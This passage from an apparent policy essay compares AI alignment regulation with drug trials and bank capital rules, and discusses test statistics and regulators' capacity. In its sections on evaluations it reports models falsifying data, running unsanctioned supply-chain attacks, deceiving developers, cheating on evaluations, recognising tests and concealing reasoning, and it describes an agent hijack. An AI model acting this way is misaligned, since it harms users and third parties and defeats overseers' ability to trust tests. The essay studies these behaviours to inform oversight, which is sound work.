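| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

By this calculation, the 2.5% convention is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. The published version (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

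These figures are less precise than they look. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs in trials worked instead of 50%, the best error rate would be 51.2%. The cut-off would then be just below zero, so a drug could pass even if patients did slightly worse on it than on the placebo. The calculation also uses the same value of 0.07 for every drug, however toxic. It assumes that the quality of the drugs is fixed, although companies might submit more poor candidates if a useless one had a 28% chance of approval.

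The FDA does treat deadly diseases differently, but mostly by other means. Since 1992 it has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a laboratory measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit, or the FDA can withdraw the drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign that such programmes relaxed the statistical cut-off. The FDA recently drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which can take account of what researchers knew before a trial. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the draft, notes that the draft's first proposed approach to trial design is still to calibrate to the rate of false approvals.

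### Fixed weights for bank loans

Banks make loans mostly with borrowed money, including deposits. The rest of their funding, called capital, comes from shareholders and absorbs losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses on its loans. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from the major financial centres, agreed that banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, with each asset weighted by its risk.

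This agreement, known as Basel I, used simple weights. A $100 million loan to a company required $8 million of capital, and the same amount in home mortgages required $4 million. A loan of that size to another bank in a developed country required $1.6 million. A loan to the government of almost any developed country required no capital.

An inspector could check these weights without understanding a bank's business. But banks had to hold as much capital against a loan to a sound company as against a loan to a struggling one, which would pay more interest. They therefore had a reason to sell their safest company loans and keep the riskier ones. Raising or lowering the 8% could not have fully fixed the rule, because it was too strict for some loans and too lax for others.

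### Relying on credit ratings

Basel II, which the committee published in 2004, offered banks two ways to calculate weights that followed risk more closely. Under the simpler one, the weight on a company loan depended on the borrower's rating from an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's. A loan to a company with a top rating needed a fifth as much capital as before.

American regulators had already tied banks' capital requirements for some securities to credit ratings in 2001, relying on the rating agencies to judge which securities were safe. A bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of highly rated securities backed by similar mortgages.

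The rating agencies often did not know how risky mortgage securities were. Their models underestimated how many mortgages would default together if house prices fell across the whole country, a mistake like the one critics had seen in the Reactor Safety Study. The company selling a security also chose and paid the agency that rated it, so an agency that was too strict could lose business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the 2008 crisis, found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

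In 2010 Congress told US regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. This ended the regulators' reliance on the rating agencies' judgement, but they then had to find another way to measure the same risk.

### Letting banks measure their own risk

Larger banks could instead use their own risk models under Basel II, if their supervisor approved them. The regulators kept control of the formula, and the bank supplied the most important number in it, the probability that a borrower would default within a year. For a company loan, the required capital as a share of the loan was

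$$K = \text{LGD} \times \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{PD}) + \sqrt{R}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right) - \text{PD}\right] \times M$$

PD is the bank's estimate of the probability of default, and LGD is the share of the loan it would lose in a default. $R$ measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, $M$ adjusts for the length of the loan, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution. The capital requirement is meant to cover unexpected losses in all but the worst year in a thousand.

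The case for this approach was that banks know their borrowers better than supervisors do. But a bank can hold less capital if it reports less risk. With standard values for the other inputs, a $100 million loan with a 1% probability of default requires about $7.4 million of capital. If the bank reports 0.5%, it needs only about $5.6 million. A supervisor looking at that one loan could hardly tell which estimate was right, since the borrower will almost certainly repay in either case.

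Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, studied how German banks used this freedom. Because Germany introduced the new approach in stages, the researchers could compare individual loans under the banks' models with loans still under the traditional rules. A 2015 version of the study reports that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. In the example above, an error of half a percentage point cuts the required capital by a quarter.

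Honest mistakes could explain part of this gap, because banks had built their models on data from before the financial crisis. However, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, an earlier paper that used the German credit register, found no such error in the estimates for loans under the traditional approach, where a lower estimate saved no capital. Behn and colleagues also found that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain. Loans under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had told their supervisors.

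Large banks, which could afford to build models, gained at the expense of smaller ones. In a research brief, Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. They give strong evidence against relying on a bank's own estimates but weaker evidence for simple weights, which banks had found ways around under Basel I.

In 2017 the Basel Committee reached a compromise that lets banks keep using their models but stops their total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. The EU began phasing in this floor in 2025. If a bank made only loans like the one in the example, and the standard weight was 100%, the floor would require $5.8 million of capital per loan. A bank that reported half the true risk would still hold about $1.6 million less per loan than an honest one. The floor therefore limits the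 gain from underreporting but leaves much of the incentive.

### Regulating alignment without a decisive trial

A drug trial tests whether a fixed molecule improves a chosen outcome in a certain kind of patient. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent for alignment. They would have to choose which failures to count and which tasks to test, and a model may behave differently if it detects the test. Until they do agree, an alignment regulator is closer to a bank supervisor, who depends on measurements from firms that have a reason to distort them.

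An alignment regulator may find it harder to detect underreporting than a bank supervisor does. Behn and colleagues could expose the underreporting by banks because banks make thousands of loans and everyone can see which borrowers default. An AI developer may not notice that an agent has exceeded its permissions, or may keep quiet about it. For frequent, minor failures, a regulator could have developers predict how often their agents will exceed their permissions, then check those predictions against a sample of logs from real use. There would be too few catastrophic failures to make the same comparison.

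AI models also change after approval. Vioxx was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so five years of evidence applied to the product still on sale. A developer can retrain a model, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools within weeks. Developers would have to leave known flaws uncorrected if every change required a new trial lasting years, but without any new trials, the original approval would soon be weak evidence about the product in use.

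Some of the rules for drug trials would be useful even without a settled test. Regulators could require a developer to say in advance what would count as a failure, and to report every run. Otherwise the developer could decide afterwards that an agent's worst runs came from a faulty test environment and leave them out, much as the makers of Anturane left out patients who had died. People who do not know which model produced a run could judge whether it failed. These rules would make it harder to skew the results, but they would not make a poor test predict behaviour in use.

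The FDA had no settled science of trials in 1962 either. According to Bren, a senior FDA official recalled that most people did not know how to run a controlled trial when the law first required one. *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* (Greene and Podolsky, 2012) describes the agency of the time as "threadbare". The agency learned partly by reviewing older drugs, which took more than 20 years and in which officials saw nearly every way a study can be badly run. It first defined an adequate and well-controlled study in 1970.

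The FDA later improved on industry practice. Most companies used to raise each patient's dose gradually during a trial, which made it hard to tell what each dose did. In the early 1980s the FDA began urging them to assign patients to fixed doses at random, and regulators in Europe and Japan later adopted the same principle. This is a counterexample to Depp's claim that regulators can only require techniques that people already use, although the account comes from FDA officials, who have reason to credit their own agency.

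This history is a good reason to think that a government can demand evidence before the science is mature. But the FDA started with an advantage that AI regulators lack. British researchers had already randomised patients in a trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, soon after the Second World War, so the FDA mainly had to refine and spread an existing method. The agency also had time to spend eight years defining an adequate study, because patients' bodies worked the same way throughout. AI changed greatly in the eight years to 2026, since the best language models at the start of that period struggled to write a coherent page.

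## Whether tests can show that a model meets an alignment standard

The FDA could base its standard on the randomised trial, but a government that wants a performance standard for alignment has to base it on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers have become fairly good at showing that a model can do something dangerous. Showing that it won't do so without being asked is much harder.

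### Can it do this, and will it?

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether AI agents could break into a well-defended organisation. Each agent started with a computer on the network and had to recover an administrator's scrambled password. The testers did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the testers expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

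Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than intended. The test is therefore weak evidence that the models could break into a particular company, but strong evidence that they can plan and carry out a long attack on their own. A model that fails such a test might still succeed with better tools or a larger budget.

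An alignment test would check whether an agent breaks into a network without being told to. The tester has to set an innocent task that leaves an opportunity for misconduct, then wait. Scoring is also harder than in a capability test, where the agent either recovers the password or doesn't, because someone has to judge whether an action exceeded the agent's authority. A single success is enough to show a capability, but alignment depends on how often the model would misbehave across all the situations it will meet. A model that detects the test may also behave better than usual.

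Misaligned behaviour can also make a capability test unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Its estimate for one model was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A rule that imposed extra duties above 100 hours would cover that model under only one of the three scoring methods. The problem is widespread, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

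### How many trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose a standard says that an agent may exceed its authority in no more than a share $p$ of its tasks. If the true rate is exactly $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$ needs enough clean trials to push that chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

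The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. The table's last column is based on a cost of $168 per trial, the median for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost at $168 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $504,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $504 million |
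| 1 in a billion, as in aviation | 3 billion | $504 billion |

Many trials would be far cheaper than this, but an agent that misbehaves only after hours of frustration needs long ones.

Requiring a clean record also produces false restrictions. A model that fails once in 3,000 tasks on average has a third of the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it would fail at least once in 3,000 trials 63% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 60,000. The regulator could allow a few failures, but testers would then need more trials. If one failure is allowed, they need about 4,700 trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

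Real tests have used samples large enough to measure moderately rare failures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. Those 20,000 runs put the failure rate with the explanation below about 1 in 6,700, but the rate without it was about 1 in 590, more than ten times higher. The low rate for one prompt did not carry over to a very similar one.

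### Trials that differ from real use

The $3/p$ rule assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the situations in which people will use the model. Testers usually write their own scenarios instead, and often produce many versions of each. Suppose they make 100 versions of each of 30 scenarios, and the model behaves the same way in every version of a scenario. They have run 3,000 trials but learned only as much as they would from 30. If they saw no failures, they could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

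Even independent trials give misleading results if they come from the wrong situations. UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 shows how much the situation can matter. UK AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the whole scenario, including the internet, so Astra could do no real damage.

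Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive developers, and in some runs it first won their trust with harmless contributions. OpenAI reports this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly.

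If testers had used only the explicit instructions, they would have estimated a rate of 0.4%. If one task in ten left the matter open, the overall rate would be about 1.6%, four times as high. UK AISI chose unusually tempting tasks, so neither figure applies to ordinary use. But to choose a representative test, a regulator would need to know how customers will word their instructions, and nobody knows that in advance.

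A low average failure rate gives little protection against people who want to misuse a model, because they choose their inputs deliberately and can keep trying. If a model complies with one malicious request in 1,000, an attacker who tries 1,000 different versions has a 63% chance of at least one success.

### A certificate based on a public limit

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certification scheme with two stages. In the first, a public authority decides what probability of failure is acceptable and for what range of inputs. They treat this as a value judgement, with consequences for who is liable if something goes wrong. In the second stage, a statistical tool called RoMA estimates whether the system meets the limit, without access to its internal workings. RoMA works as follows:

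1. Take one input and make many small random changes to it.
2. For each changed input, record how confident the system is in its leading wrong answer.
3. Check whether these confidence scores follow a normal curve, and transform them mathematically if they don't.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would cross the threshold that counts as a failure.

A companion tool repeats this for a random sample of inputs and adds a margin of error.

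RoMA avoids the $3/p$ limit by measuring how close the system comes to failing, so it can estimate the rate of failures the tester has never seen. Suppose the threshold lies five standard deviations above the average score. A normal curve then implies about one failure in 3.5 million. But if the scores follow a curve with fatter tails (Student's $t$ with five degrees of freedom), the system would fail about once in 1,500. The two curves look similar in the middle, and a hundred samples would often be too few to tell them apart.

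Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact calculations on networks of about 300 neurons that help aircraft avoid collisions. It took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. They acknowledge that scores do not always follow a normal curve, for example when a language model is given text with random typing errors. They also exclude deliberate attacks.

Their demonstration uses an automatic braking system, for which a small change to an image is easy to define. A coding agent is harder to fit into the scheme, because researchers have no agreed measure of a small change to its task and no confidence score that rises as the agent gets closer to exceeding its authority. The first stage would still be useful, because a government that had to publish the failure rate it would accept could no longer leave that choice to whoever designed the test.

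### Two sets of tests that disagree

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment too, and concluded it was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's simulations ranked the two models in the opposite order. The rates for completed attacks in the last row of this table come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| What the tester counted | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
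|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying or bypassing an action that a safety monitor had blocked | OpenAI | 5% of runs | 0% |
| Working around a warning in an office task | OpenAI | 64% of runs | 19% |
| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned hacking exercise | OpenAI | 55.4% of runs | 0% |
| Serious misconduct in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 flags | 34 flags |
| Completing an unrequested attack on outside software | UK AISI | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% |

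The third and fifth rows are the most surprising pair, since both tests gave the model a very hard hacking exercise and a forbidden shortcut. Skill may be part of the explanation. Completing a supply-chain attack takes planning and patience, so Sol may have attempted some that it could not finish. Astra was also more careful than Sol in that it often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

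The 29.2% is more than twice the 12% (60 of 499) in OpenAI's card, although both come from UK AISI's simulations of the same model. The two figures may not count the same runs or actions. If a standard allowed such behaviour in up to 20% of runs, Astra would pass on the 12% figure and fail on the 29.2% figure. A regulator that picks a test is therefore also deciding, perhaps unknowingly, which models will pass.

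### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run in 2025. Testers usually measure it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In Apollo's tests, 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high level of reasoning effort showed awareness, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

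The size of the error caused by evaluation awareness depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks that it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests at random, the tester will measure 1% and could correct the figure by doubling it. But if it recognises exactly the tests that contain a temptation to misbehave, the tester will measure zero, however many trials they run.

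OpenAI tried to check for this problem in its simulated coding tasks. After it removed cases in which either model's reasoning showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but the check excludes only awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI also reports in the same card that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

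OpenAI's later card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and similar results on most alignment tests. The blogger thinks the similar results mean OpenAI is losing ground. They are at least weaker evidence of alignment than the earlier model's results, because the newer model may have recognised more of the tests.

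Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the 29.2% figure would be weak evidence of how it behaves outside a test, and blocking it on that basis could be a false restriction. However, a model is not well aligned if it is harmless only when it guesses correctly, and models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their authority.

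### Comparing tests with behaviour in use

The best way to check a test would be to use it to predict how often a model will misbehave after release, then count how often it does. OpenAI's simulated coding tasks were a step in this direction. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's work, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had each model produce a new final step. Another AI model simulated the responses of the software tools. When a judge model was given a real record and a simulated one from Astra and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. Perfect imitation would give about 50%.

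The tasks came from real work, so they are more representative than invented scenarios, though OpenAI cautions that they are a better guide to risk inside the company than among its customers. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the $3/p$ rule, the rate of such misbehaviour is below about 1 in 18,000, if the monitor misses nothing. If customers gave the model 10 million similar tasks a day, that limit would still be consistent with more than 500 such events daily.

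OpenAI also monitors tool use by its external customers for misaligned behaviour, so it could compare its predictions with the rates it observes after release. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly recommends testing throughout a system's life, because pre-release results often fail to predict performance in use.

*Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine cyber evaluation that UK AISI ran in July 2026 with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Misconduct seen in simulations can therefore also occur in real settings. But because these agents were working on hacking tasks with some filters off, the 10 in 122 rate is not an estimate of how often an office assistant would misbehave.

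UK AISI based its September simulations on incidents of this kind, and they reproduced the behaviour. It describes how to detect failures that earlier models have not shown as an "urgent and open technical question". A government that bases its tests on past incidents would have the same difficulty detecting new kinds of failure.

Outsiders often can't repeat a developer's tests. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce, because developers withhold the prompts, scoring rules or model versions. Publishing everything is also risky, since a developer could train its next model on the published test, and some tests contain dangerous information. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let approved reviewers see sensitive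 material in confidence. A developer that refused even this could not use the result to claim that a model was safe enough to release.

### Faults that tests have found

Tests have found faults that developers had missed. In 2025, specialists at CAISI, the US government's test centre, found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They at first thought that attackers could not exploit the vulnerabilities, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent through malicious instructions. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

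This tested security more than alignment, but it shows that government testers can find a fault the developer did not know about. They did not need to estimate how often attackers would strike, because a working attack was enough to prove the fault existed.

Alignment test results also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, links the decision to the risk of attacks like those UK AISI had simulated.

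OpenAI gave up or postponed the income from a new product, so it presumably found the tests informative. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it avoided a false approval or made a false restriction, because the public never used the model. OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-6.1 Astra and could compare it with earlier versions, so a regulator with only the scores would have had less reason to trust them. OpenAI acted without a legal standard, so the case shows that a cautious developer can act on a bad result, but a less cautious one might ignore it.

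### Standards that today's tests could support

Today's tests could support a rule that delays a model's release after a serious failure. If a model attacks outside software in 29% of runs on a set test, ten independent runs would reveal at least one attack 97% of the time, so the regulator would need only a small number of runs. The developer should be able to contest the result, but only with evidence that the test was unrealistic or the scoring was wrong.

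A pass deserves much less weight. In the earlier example, five of 100 models were unsafe. If a test catches three of the five and never fails a safe model, two of the 97 models that pass are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 5% to about 2%. If the unsafe models can detect the test and it catches only one of them, four of the 99 that pass are unsafe. The regulator would then learn almost nothing from a pass, and a certificate could mislead customers who took it as proof of safety.

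Numerical limits are feasible for common, minor failures in a narrow job. A regulator could limit unauthorised refunds by a customer-service agent to fewer than 1 in 100 cases, and check this with a random sample of logs from real use. It could also require developers to report how many trials they ran, how they chose the scenarios and how often the model showed awareness that it was being tested. An inspector can verify that information even when the test is imperfect.

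Testers can also examine the controls around a model, as in Barrett and colleagues' coding agent example. But according to Help Net Security, UK AISI has warned that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. A control that worked against one model would therefore need to be retested with the next.

No current test could support a certificate that a general-purpose agent will cause a catastrophe in fewer than one in a million tasks. The tester would need to run about 3 million trials without a catastrophe. Those trials would have to represent uses that customers have not yet invented, and the tester would need some assurance that the model had not recognised them as tests. More money would pay for the trials, but it would not solve the other two problems.

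## Whether governments have the experts, and whether the experts agree

Someone in government has to choose the tests, read the results and judge whether a developer's explanation is good enough. Three bodies do most of this work for frontier models: the US centre now called CAISI, UK AISI, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

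| | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million appropriation (fiscal 2026) | About £66 million a year (2026) | €46.5 million (2025) |
| Staff | Probably fewer than 85 (2026) | About 250, of whom about 90 are technical (August 2025) | About 145, of whom about 36 oversee the most capable models (August 2026) |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Since 2 August 2026: demand documents, evaluate models, order their withdrawal, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
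| Access to models | Voluntary; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 and restored in October | Compulsory on request since 2 August 2026 |

Reports differ on how far the US centre's funding lags behind UK AISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times the US centre's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Most of the difference arises because Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to the US centre's appropriation. That appropriation was $10 million, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Mint's *AI oversight* gives UK AISI's annual budget as about £66 million, or $89 million at $1.35 to the pound, which is 5.9 times the US centre's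 funding with the loan and 8.9 times its funding without it. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times the US centre's staff, which is the basis for the estimate that the US centre has fewer than 85 staff.

These sums are small compared with the cost of measuring rare failures. If each trial cost as much as a run on Zero Energy, the simulated company network, 3,000 trials would use about 5% of the US appropriation to test one model for one kind of failure. Three million trials would cost more than five times UK AISI's annual budget.

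Both governments may spend more. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that Britain announced another £120 million for UK AISI in October 2026. In the US, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would give the centre $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs about $100 million, but FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly what the centre would need.

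### How many people the AI Office has

Counts of the AI Office's specialists vary. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit. A few days later, *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, gave 37.

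The Associated Press reported at about the same time that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That is very close to the size of the existing unit, so AP may have been describing the people already there. The Commission confirmed that it was recruiting contract staff for two of the office's units, but the increase will come during 2027.

The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that the work will probably take more than 150 people, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Both figures are more than four times the unit's present staff of 36. No regulator has had this workload before, so both could be well off, but it is hard to see how 36 people could check every major developer's models closely. Sayash Kapoor,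 who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told Associated Press that a tester has to look at every step an agent took. An agent may book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way.

The office's legal powers partly make up for its size. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, whereas UK AISI has to ask for them. The Commission may also interview a company's employees during an investigation, and it has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May 2026, before these powers took effect, the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. By September, the EU had access to most of the latest models, according to a Commission spokesman.

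The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. In one set, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The office still needs people who can notice when an answer leaves something out.

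### Why experts are hard to hire

The AI Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. EU officials pay little tax, which narrows the gap slightly. If the US centre paid $1 million salaries, its appropriation would cover ten people and leave nothing for computing.

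Hiring rules and delays, as well as pay, make it hard for the AI Office to recruit specialists. It can hire only EU citizens, is under pressure to balance their nationalities, and takes months to make an offer, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and it pays more than ordinary civil service jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025. A government that wants specialists could therefore change its hiring rules before trying to match the laboratories' salaries.

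The AI Office has also been slow to fill its senior posts. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until December 2025, when *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the appointment. Delescluse has two decades of experience in digital policy and a doctorate in neuroscience, but no specialist background in AI safety. That may not matter much, since he manages a unit that has recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. The lack of a lead scientific adviser to evaluate general-purpose models was probably more serious. That post was still empty a year after applications closed.

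Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that the American centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short appointments would keep the centre's knowledge current, but an official who hopes to return to an AI laboratory has a reason not to offend it, which is one way regulatory capture begins.

Governments can also hire outside evaluators. The AI Office has engaged independent researchers, including some from METR, according to 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*. METR also investigated the July attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation. Regulators and developers thus draw on the same small group of specialists, though this does not show that METR is biased. Outside evaluators often need developers' permission to examine a model, unless a regulator can compel access for them.

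### Experts whom nobody has to heed

The American centre illustrates the difference between expertise and influence. Transformer reports that people in Washington consider its technical staff among the strongest in the city. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He was removed because he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

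Burns's removal illustrates a problem for every government. Most people who know how to build frontier models learned it at the companies that build them. Geoffrey Irving, for example, came to UK AISI from Google DeepMind. A government that excludes such people loses most of the expertise it needs, but if it hires them, critics can reasonably ask whether they will favour a former employer or punish its rivals. Requiring them to disclose financial interests and barring them from handling a former employer's models would address some of this concern without excluding anyone.

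In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, CNA reported. Critics worry that officials there could alter or mute findings that displease the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money by being closer to the president. Both could happen, but the ban on publishing makes the critics' concern harder to dismiss, because outsiders cannot compare a decision with the test results behind it.

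The centre's instructions are also narrower than an alignment standard would require. The Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025 and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. An AI agent that exceeds its authority may cause a cyberattack, but it may also do harm outside those three areas. The department also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which may make it awkward for the centre to report that an American model needs stricter rules.

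UK AISI has no binding powers either, but developers have acted on its work and published some of it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found. This is only weak evidence that the American staff are less able. They found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that some of their testing takes place in classified settings, so a public document might leave out what they found.

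UK AISI also has better connections inside its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But it depends on foreign companies and a foreign government's consent. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities considered them secure. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* calls this a request and reports that the administration reversed it in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Britain's AI minister was asked whether the new arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

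### What the experts would require

A government with enough specialists would still have to find out whether they recommend the same rules. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sent a survey to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports how far they agreed with 50 statements about what laboratories should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. The average response to every statement was agreement. About 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict how people use the models, and have specialists try to make the models misbehave.

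This is unusually strong agreement, though the sample is small and the organisers chose whom to ask. If all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed, support would have been about 54%. That is unlikely, but people who favour safety rules may be more willing to fill in a survey about them. Company employees agreed with the statements more strongly on average than academics and civil society respondents did, so support for the practices did not come only from outside the industry.

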